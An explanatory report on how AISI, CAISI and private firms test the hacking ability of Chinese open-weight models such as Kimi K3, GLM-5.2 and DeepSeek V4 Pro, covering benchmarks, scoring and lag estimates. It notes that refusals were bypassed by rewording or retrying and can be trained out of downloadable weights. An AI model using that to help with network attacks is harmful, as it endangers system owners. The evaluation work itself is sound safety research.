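# Cyber-offence capability in Chinese open-weight AI models and how outsiders assess it

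## What are these models, and what can an outsider see of them?

Several Chinese companies train large AI models and publish them for anyone to download. The models are good at writing software, and that skill carries over to finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. Governments and network operators want to know whether the models can carry out cyberattacks, and how much people outside the companies can learn about this ability.

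The leading Chinese open-weight models can attack computer networks, at least in tests. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a Chinese model that anyone can download now attacks simulated company networks about as well as a model to which the American company Anthropic restricts access. Outsiders can learn much less about what the developers have built but not released, or about whether the Chinese state runs something stronger, because nearly all the public evidence comes from models that the companies chose to release.

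### Open and closed weights

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model completes text and tasks well, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and get answers. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights on a public site, usually the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where anyone can download them to run the model or train it further.

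Not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) puts the size of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so running the model requires a server full of datacentre chips. But people can rent such servers, and cloud companies host many open-weight models and sell access to them by the request.

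Releasing a model's weights is also much less than releasing everything. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes model access as a spectrum from systems that a company uses only internally, through paid access, to the full release of weights, data and code. Zhang places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become downloadable, because the developer then loses control of the model. The Chinese models are just past that boundary, as their weights can be downloaded, but they are well short of full release.

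### The developers

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Z.ai, also based in Beijing, makes the GLM series. Tsinghua University researchers founded it in 2019 as Zhipu AI, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2026, Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong. V4-Pro is the main DeepSeek model tested so far.

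The fourth developer, the technology group Alibaba, makes the Qwen family and has published the weights of one top-tier model but not those of its successor. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Alibaba first published the weights of a top-tier "Max" model in August 2026, with Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen4-Max followed three months later. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model is available only through Alibaba's own apps and its API, the paid interface through which programs send requests to a model. Outsiders can therefore test Qwen4-Max only by sending it prompts, whereas they can also examine the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

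Most people who use these models have no interest in hacking. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) draws on a collection of 21 million scientific articles. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of language models, 22 per cent used Qwen, compared with 62 per cent of those that used several families. Any policy that treats the models as weapons also affects these users.

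### Ability, willingness, use and harm

The programmer of a clinic's online booking form might reserve space for a surname of forty letters and forget to make the program check the length. That oversight is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could abuse. An over-long name might only crash the form. An exploit is an input carefully built to use the flaw for the attacker's purpose, which here might be to make the clinic's web server run commands sent from outside.

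The attacker still has no patient records, because those are on another machine. In a network attack, the attacker continues from the web server, finds a password that an administrator left in a file, uses it to log in to the next machine, and repeats the process until they reach the records. Building the exploit takes deep knowledge of one program, while getting through the network takes planning and persistence over many steps. A model can be strong at one and weak at the other.

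Cyber-offence capability is how well a model can do any of this when somebody directs it to. The same ability helps defenders, since the clinic can repair the flaw if it is the first to find it. Developers train for this ability deliberately. Z.ai had its GLM-5.3 model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

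A model's willingness to help with an attack is separate from its ability to do so. Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, so a capable model may be less willing to help than a weak one. CAISI measured ability and willingness separately in GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused the exploit-building tasks that testers gave it without stating one. Its refusals seem to have depended more on the wording of a request than on the task itself. Refusals also give little assurance about a model whose weights are public, because users can train the refusals away.

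Evidence that someone has used a model in a real attack has to come from victims, investigators or the companies that host the models, because a model's ability and willingness don't show it. Whether an attack does damage depends largely on how well the target has defended itself. After jointly testing Kimi K3, the two government institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, "when directed to do so and given initial network access" (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In the booking-form example, that means the attacker is already inside the clinic's network and nobody is monitoring it.

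### What leaves the company and what stays inside

An open-weight release gives outsiders the model's weights, and often some documents and code. Moonshot published Kimi K3 with a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run the model, The Decoder reported. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot described how it had collected the training data but did not release them. For Z.ai's GLM-5.2, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the weights and a paid API as available, and the training data and model-specific methods as undisclosed. Dunivin treats such partial disclosure as common in generative AI, and includes the procedures for filtering training data among the things developers tend to withhold.

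A tester who has the weights can run the model thousands of times for only the cost of computing, remove its refusals, train it further on hacking tasks, and record its internal activity as it works. But weights can't be read like the source code of an ordinary program. Nobody can look through 2.8 trillion numbers and find the part that deals with exploits, or work out from them a full list of the documents the model learned from. The developer keeps the records needed to answer such questions directly.

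| What stays inside the company | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model studied attack material, and whether it had already seen the test questions |
| Training records | Which skills the developer rewarded, and for how long |
| Earlier builds | How much a later change really added or took away |
| Internal tests | What the developer knew about the model before release |
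| User logs | Who asks the developer's own service for help with attacks, and what they get |

Once a model's weights are published, even its developer can't keep complete user logs. Moonshot can log requests to its own service, but it has no logs from copies running on other people's servers.

### Three objects under one name

A claim about "Kimi K3.1 Pro" or "GLM-5.3" may refer to the published weights, the model that the developer serves to customers, or an internal build that was never released. Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

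The published weights are the most reliable evidence outsiders have. The files do not change after download, so two testers can examine the same model and check each other's results.

The served model is the one that answers customers' requests. It may run on the published weights, but the developer can add filters or hidden instructions, compress the weights to save money, or switch to a newer build overnight. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially tests of safeguards. It chose a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to serve that version. It also checked its set-up by reproducing scores that Z.ai had reported on a science test and a mathematics test. These checks make it likely that the published and served versions of GLM-5.2 had much the same ability in July 2026, but they don't show what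 the service runs today.

Outsiders may at first be able to test only the served model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model as the company's "most capable 3T-class open-weight model", but at launch on 24 October 2026 customers could use it only through Moonshot's apps and API. The weights were due by 4 November. Maier pointed out that until then "open-weight" described what Moonshot intended to release, and no outsider could check the company's figures.

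Unreleased builds are the hardest to study. Developers train many versions of a model before the one they publish, and some of these may be better at hacking than the published one. Moonshot says it measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before release. If that is true, the company has or once had a build that was better at writing exploits. Outsiders have only Moonshot's account of how that build performed.

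Z.ai's GLM-5.3 moved between these categories within a few weeks. At its launch in August 2026, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. KrASIA reported that Z.ai at first planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for partners and verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with the partners, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. After that, identity checks could protect only Z.ai's own service. Non-partners cannot tell whether the partners examined the exact build that Z.ai released.

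### Who does the testing

Two government bodies publish most of the detailed assessments. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. AISI, its British counterpart, has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading AI models since 2023. Both can test a Chinese model without the developer's permission once its weights are public. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. AISI also did not use the developers' own services for the tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

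Their access varies from test to test, though. The two institutes released their joint findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights, and ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that in AISI's December test, Kimi K3.1 Pro ran through an API in the form Moonshot released, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled.

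The institutes test American closed-weight models using special versions without the filters that ordinary customers meet, and only the developer can supply those versions. They can modify a Chinese open-weight model however they like, but they have no inside view of how it was made. A comparison between the two types of model therefore rests on different kinds of access, even when the tasks are identical.

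Private testers of the same models include Irregular, a security firm that specialises in measuring what AI models can do in an attack, and rival laboratories such as Anthropic. Unless a developer invites them in, as Z.ai did with its partners, they have only the weights and a paid account, like any member of the public. A laboratory like Anthropic can compare the results with those of its own unreleased models and see how people misuse its own service, which few others can do. It also sells a competing product, which is relevant when weighing its findings.

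### Why publication raises the stakes

A company that runs a closed-weight model can watch for suspicious requests, block them, ban a customer, fix a failed safeguard, or switch the model off. According to AISI's July report, a developer permanently loses these controls once it publishes the weights. People can copy the model to private machines, where nobody can monitor its use, and they can often remove its refusal training easily. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, but a licence can't replace these controls because it restrains only people who care about breaking it.

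Governments also lose a way to control who can use a model when its weights are released. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Anthropic could carry out such an order because every request to Mythos goes through a service it controls. Moonshot could not restrict the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded, even if Beijing or anyone else ordered it to.

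AISI also counts it as a benefit that a provider cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model that someone relies on, and that users can run it without sending data to anyone. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Supporters of open release add that it lets more people look for flaws and fix them. Zhang doubts that this will be enough, because an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard every way in, and because defenders cannot yet fully trust AI tools in the most important systems.

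The harm a release does also depends on what defenders have done before it. So far, closed-weight models have reached each new level of hacking ability some months before open-weight ones, which gives defenders time to repair their systems while developers can still block misuse of the strongest models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI cites, expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed-weight models in 2027.

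## How does an outside tester measure what a model can do?

On 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, CAISI judged the model's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. CAISI set up the downloaded model, gave it tools and a budget, ran it on hundreds of tasks and turned the scores into a single measure of ability. Its choices at each step could have changed the result.

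### Setting up the model

Once the weights were on its servers, CAISI had to choose a numerical precision. The full version of GLM-5.2 stores each weight in 16 bits. CAISI ran a compressed version, called FP8, which rounds each weight to eight bits. This halves the memory the weights take up but can make the model somewhat less accurate.

The testers also had to decide how much text the model could hold at once, how long its answers could be, how random its word choice could be, and how long it could reason before answering. They followed Z.ai's recommendations and set the reasoning to its maximum. Even small details of the setup can affect scores. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI left out a short prompt from Z.ai with instructions for laying out the answer.

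A mistake in the set-up can make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI's check against Z.ai's published scores, on graduate-level science questions and a school mathematics competition, suggests that the set-up was sound and that the rounding did little harm. The check is less direct evidence for hacking tests, where a model works through hundreds of steps and small errors have more time to build up. Z.ai had published no cyber scores that CAISI could try to reproduce.

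AISI and CAISI could not set up Kimi K3 this way because they tested it before its weights were released. A tester using a hosted model has to trust that it is the right build and accept that the operator can limit the number of requests and see every task. Letting the operator see the tasks is a problem for private tests, because a developer could train its next model on them.

With only some of their tests available, UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, and gave the estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models. A hosted test does have the advantage of measuring what customers of the service get.

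### Tools and a budget

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, CAISI used a scaffold from Inspect, AISI's software for running AI tests. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on an isolated machine and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. The model can read a program's source code, write an input to crash the program, and try something else if that fails. The loop ends when the model succeeds, stops trying or runs out of budget.

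On ExploitBench, CAISI limited models to 300 messages per task. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) counts turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool, because a spending limit would penalise models whose providers charge more and a time limit would penalise models whose providers happened to be slow that day.

For capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI limits how many tokens, or word fragments, a model can read and write. The scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so a simple count would include the same text many times. CAISI counts each output token in full and each new input token at 23 per cent, then adds 2 per cent of all input tokens, including repeats. A run that writes 400,000 tokens, reads a million new ones and processes 18.5 million input tokens in total uses up the budget of one million weighted tokens. AISI's researchers count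 all tokens equally, so their budgets are not directly comparable with CAISI's.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer generations of models usually make better use of large token budgets, both to solve harder tasks and to solve them more reliably. They recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets instead of at a single one. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Repeated runs add up, since five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 for one model at that average.

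### Narrow tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a string of characters, called the flag, behind a weakness in a system. To find it, the model might have to break a badly designed cipher or trick a website into revealing a file. Scoring needs no judgement, because the tester only checks whether the model produced the exact string.

AISI has 96 narrow tasks of this general type, covering skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web attacks and cryptography. For its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed-weight models, AISI used 70 of them, so that it could include results from older models. It sorts them by the experience a person would typically need:

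| Level | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model got five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score was its average success rate. The expert level has only eight tasks, so solving one more of them in all five attempts raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

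AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to express a model's ability as the length of task the model can complete. Within the 2.5-million-token limit, for example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI keeps the limit low because, without it, the strongest models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate a time. The low limit keeps old and new models comparable, but it understates what the newest can do.

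Other testers have similar collections. CAISI built CTF-Archive from 285 difficult challenges on a training platform run by Arizona State University. Irregular supplies developers with private challenges, which a model can't have memorised from the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, describes a set of 50. Each starts on a fresh machine with no internet access, and the model may run up to 1,000 commands. In some challenges the model can read the target's source code or program files, and in others it can only probe a running system from outside.

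Narrow tasks are quick to run and easy to repeat, but they test one skill at a time, and every puzzle has a planted solution. Ghanem (2025), *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists a lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of traditional capture-the-flag tests. Reflection's engineers add that their set doesn't test whether a model can keep its access to a system after breaking in, find new flaws on a large scale, or attack well-protected real targets.

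### ExploitBench

Many earlier tests of exploit building counted a crash as success, though a crash is often only the first step, as in the booking-form example. Lee, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon and the security company Bugcrowd, designed ExploitBench to record how far a model gets after the crash.

For each of the 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model gets a machine with the vulnerable source code, working copies of V8, debugging tools and a short description of the flaw. It also gets the patch that V8's developers wrote to fix the flaw, but no example of an input that triggers it. All 41 flaws date from 2024 or later, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of them against the version of V8 then in use.

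Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 capability flags, which here are milestones and not hidden strings:

| Stage | What the model has to demonstrate | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Its input reaches the code that the patch changed | 2 |
| Triggering | Its input makes the vulnerable version misbehave, for instance by crashing, when the fixed version does not | 3 |
| Control inside the engine | It can read, write or forge data within V8's protected memory area | 4 |
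| Control outside the protected area | It can find where parts of the program sit in memory, and read or write anywhere in the process | 5 |
| Takeover | It can redirect the program, and finally run code of its own choosing | 2 |

The last flag is arbitrary code execution, at which point the attacker's own instructions run on the target.

A program awards the flags. To test whether an exploit can read any part of memory, the program puts a random number outside V8's protected area, gives the exploit the address, and checks whether the exploit returns the right number. To show arbitrary code execution, the exploit has to rename V8's main thread to a random label, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. The program repeats each check three times with different random values, and the exploit must pass every time, so a lucky guess or an address copied from an earlier attempt does not earn a flag.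 The model can submit as many attempts as it likes and keeps every flag it has earned.

The public version of ExploitBench can also prompt a model that has stopped working or has gone fifty turns without submitting anything. Lee and Brumley report those results separately because the prompts helped some models and hurt others. With prompting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained control inside the engine on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and left the prompting on, so its scores are not directly comparable with Lee and Brumley's main figures.

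CAISI's score is the percentage of all available flags that a model captures, so it doesn't show how many flaws the model fully exploited. If all 16 flags applied to every flaw, a model that only reached the patched code each time would score 12.5 per cent, and one that also captured every flag for triggering the flaw would score 31 per cent without ever taking control of a target. UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32 per cent, yet the model did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. A model with the same score could instead have taken over a few targets completely and made little progress on the rest, so it helps to read the percentage alongside the number of flaws exploited to the end.

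ExploitBench gives the model the patch, so its tasks resemble the work of an attacker who studies a newly published fix and then attacks people who haven't installed it. They don't test whether the model can discover an unknown flaw. The tasks also cover only V8, which is well protected, so a model that fails them might still be able to exploit the software on an office printer. The tests run V8 in a small stand-alone program, outside the full browser, and end before the attacker has to use the control it has gained.

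### Cyber ranges

An attack on a company involves many steps on many machines, and a model has to follow a coherent plan throughout. To test this, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, one later stage is tampering with the system that builds and delivers the company's software, and the last is stealing data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

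The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether the model can break in. In the July comparison, AISI gave most models ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. No model can hold that much text at once. In other long runs, McFadyen and colleagues had the scaffold replace older parts of the conversation with a summary written by the model, so a model that summarises badly can lose track of what it has found. AISI reports the average number of steps completed and how many runs reached the end. A model that always stops at step 16 has the same average as one that finishes half its runs and completes no steps in the others, though the second is much more dangerous.

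The average also counts every step equally, but TechInformed points out that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Going from step 11 to step 17 may therefore take a larger improvement than going from step 1 to step 7.

It can also be hard to know why a model got stuck. It may lack the skill for the next step or have lost track of a long task, and AISI says it can't tell which from its step counts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview at first failed to complete *Cooling Tower*, another AISI range, whose final target is industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. The failure therefore revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

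The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. By December 2026, AISI had moved on to ranges with stronger protection. Faisal reports that one of them, Doing Life, has live antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. Martin noted that there was still nobody watching the network and responding to the attack.

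### Putting models on one scale

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench and 39.3 per cent on CTF-Archive. An average of the two would mean little, because the tests differ in difficulty and not every model has been run on both. CAISI instead uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using the record of which models solved which tasks.

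In the version that CAISI uses, the probability p that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and p is the probability that the model succeeds. When θ − δ is zero, the model succeeds half the time. As ability rises above difficulty, p approaches 1, and as it falls below, p approaches 0.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. A task that even strong models usually fail gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ. The method can also estimate missing results. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive challenges and used the fitted values to estimate its score on the whole set.

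The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, for example, has odds of 9 to 1. The odds equal e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in ability multiplies a model's odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI scales its scores so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds, as in chess ratings.

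Suppose the stronger of two models solves a task half the time, so its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points lower has a tenth of those odds, or one success for every ten failures. It solves the task in 1 attempt out of 11, or about 9 per cent of the time.

The same 400 points look quite different on easier or harder tasks:

| Stronger model's success rate | Its odds | Odds of a model 400 points lower | The lower model's success rate |
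|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.11 to 1 | 0.011 to 1 | 1% |

The two models look almost equal on the easiest of these tasks, and both usually fail the hardest. A benchmark separates models well only if many of its tasks are near the limit of what the models can do, so testers have to keep building harder tasks.

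CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included ability scores covering five subjects, only one of which was cyber. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro's predicted success rate is about 7 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, only 51 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the two models' margins of error overlap.

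All this assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. CAISI uses the formula of the Rasch model, a standard tool in exam research. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* lists the sufficiency of sum scores among the Rasch model's special properties. If two AI models attempt the same equally weighted tasks, the one that solves more gets the higher ability estimate, regardless of which tasks it solved. A model that is good at building exploits and poor at web attacks can therefore get the same score as a model with the opposite strengths. The assumption mattered even more for Kimi K3, because skill at exploiting V8 had to represent skill at every other kind of hacking.

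### Turning ability into months

The simplest way to measure how far an open-weight model trails closed-weight ones is to find an earlier closed-weight model with a similar score and subtract the release dates. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of four months.

CAISI's scale allows a second method that doesn't require a close match. CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line through the leading American models. A model counts as leading if it was more capable than every earlier American model. The line starts at the release of OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason at length before answering. An open-weight model's gap in months is its horizontal distance from the line. If the line rises by r points a month and the model is D points below it,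 the gap is D / r.

Suppose an open-weight model scores 200 points below the line. If the line rises by 50 points a month, the model is four months behind. If the line rises by 25 points a month, the same shortfall amounts to eight months. The gap in months can therefore shrink because the leading models are improving faster, even if open-weight models are no closer in ability.

A gap in months also measures past progress. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind because it performed like GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher. The eight-month figure is the time DeepSeek took to reach an older level, so it doesn't show how long an open-weight developer will take to reach GPT-5.5's. AISI likewise said its own figures could not predict whether future open-weight models would repeat the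 jumps that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had just made.

The same model can lag by different amounts on different tests. AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow tasks but almost seven months behind on cyber ranges, where it performed like Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Developers of open-weight models may have caught up faster in single skills than in long, planned operations. The difference could also be due to chance, since AISI has only a few ranges, and it treats their results as weaker evidence. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, AISI found a gap of five months on narrow tasks and more than seven on the cyber range The Last Ones. CAISI reported a gap of eight months, but its tests covered mathematics and science as well as hacking.

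The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and released its weights in November, which would make the lag five months. The later date matters more for defenders, because Moonshot could still block users until it released the weights. Both figures count from Mythos 5's release, but a closed-weight model may have existed inside the company that built it for months before then.

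### Why testers switch the American safeguards off

The American models in these comparisons run without the system-level filters that block some requests from ordinary customers. If the filters were on, each blocked request would count as a failure, and the models would look less capable than they are. A model downloaded from Hugging Face has no such filters unless the person running it adds them.

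CAISI tested the American and Chinese models with their refusal training in place, and did not test versions of GLM-5.2 modified to remove refusals. Some failures could therefore have been refusals rather than a lack of capability. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow tasks, AISI got past the refusal by retrying.

This kind of comparison measures ability, and so helps show how soon anyone who wants a given level of ability can get it. It doesn't measure what an ordinary customer can get from the American models. A criminal with a normal account may find a lower-scoring open-weight model more useful than a closed-weight one that refuses to help. When CAISI measured how well safeguards worked, it turned the filters back on for the American models and ran GLM-5.2 without any, as people who download it would.

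## How capable have the models proved to be?

The best Chinese model that CAISI had tested by the end of 2025 solved 40 per cent of a standard set of hacking puzzles. A year later, a Chinese open-weight model worked around antivirus software and took over a simulated company network with no human help. Closed-weight American models kept improving too, and the Chinese models still trail the best of them by several months. These are the main results, in order of publication:

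| Published | Chinese model | Tester | Result | Closed-weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 40% on Cybench | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About eight months behind, all subjects together | Similar to GPT-5 |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 21.4% on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | Completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs | Two best models: 6 and 7 of 10 |
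| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Working exploits in 12% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Irregular | Completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |
| 8 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Completed Doing Life in 3 of 10 runs | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |

The rows mostly involve different tasks. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded three times in ten on a better-protected network than the one on which Kimi K3 succeeded once, so the two figures understate how much Moonshot's models improved.

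### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI's early tests used two public benchmarks. Cybench is a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, and CVE-Bench tests whether a model can attack web applications through known flaws. CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025. The original DeepSeek R1 solved 16.7 per cent of the Cybench tasks, and DeepSeek V3.1, released seven months later, solved 40 per cent.

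Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, matched DeepSeek V3.1's 40 per cent on Cybench and scored 50.5 per cent on CVE-Bench, against V3.1's 36.7 per cent. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement. GPT-5, then three months old, solved about two-thirds of CVE-Bench and nearly three-quarters of Cybench. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, also beat Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench, with 49.5 per cent.

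AISI was also testing open-weight models in 2025, but did not publish a comparison until July 2026. It said that the open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed the best closed-weight models by six to ten months.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models across all subjects combined. AISI's July comparison covered only hacking, where the model's results were uneven. It did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4 Pro, and AISI did not count it among the leading cyber models even then.

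GLM-5.2 was a clearer advance. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it in June 2026. Its cyber capability matched that of a closed-weight model four months older. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so hacking was one of its stronger subjects. It was still well behind the strongest American models on both of CAISI's main cyber benchmarks:

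| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

If all 16 ExploitBench milestones, or flags, apply to every flaw, the percentages translate to an average of 3.4 flags per flaw for GLM-5.2 and 9.2 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2's average would fit a model that usually reaches the faulty code and sometimes makes it misbehave, while Mythos Preview's would fit one that usually goes on to take control inside the engine.

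GLM-5.2's score was 60 per cent of Mythos Preview's on capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 37 per cent on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks but worse on ExploitBench. The apparent gap between Chinese and American models therefore depends on both the test and the American model used for comparison.

AISI's results for GLM-5.2 agree with CAISI's. On narrow tasks, the model matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and it also matched OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the limit in its main comparison. The open-weight models still matched the same closed-weight models, so the lower limit had not affected which models performed equally well.

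On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled, and finished level with the older Opus 4.5.

From these results, AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It is less certain that the gap has narrowed than that it exists, because the July estimate depends on two models and AISI has published only the overall range from its 2025 tests, not the underlying scores.

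### What a run costs

The Chinese models were also much cheaper than the American models they resembled. AISI worked out these costs from the prices that developers advertise:

| What AISI priced | Chinese model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| A 100-million-token run on a cyber range | GLM-5.2: $46 | Opus 4.6: $85 |
| The same | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5: $85 |
| A narrow task that both models always solved | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
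| The same | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |

The narrow-task figures give the fairer cost comparison, because both models succeeded every time. A range run costs the same whether the model reaches the last step or gets stuck early, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got stuck earlier than Opus 4.5. AISI may have paid different amounts, because it ran the open-weight models elsewhere.

The savings hardly matter for an attack on a single valuable target, since even $85 a run is very little compared with the cost of the 20 hours of work that AISI thinks a human expert would need for The Last Ones. They matter more to somebody attacking many targets at once, because a hundred runs would cost $8,500 with either Opus model, $4,600 with GLM-5.2 and $119 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

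### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2. A week later, the joint test by the two governments' institutes showed that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the best closed-weight models.

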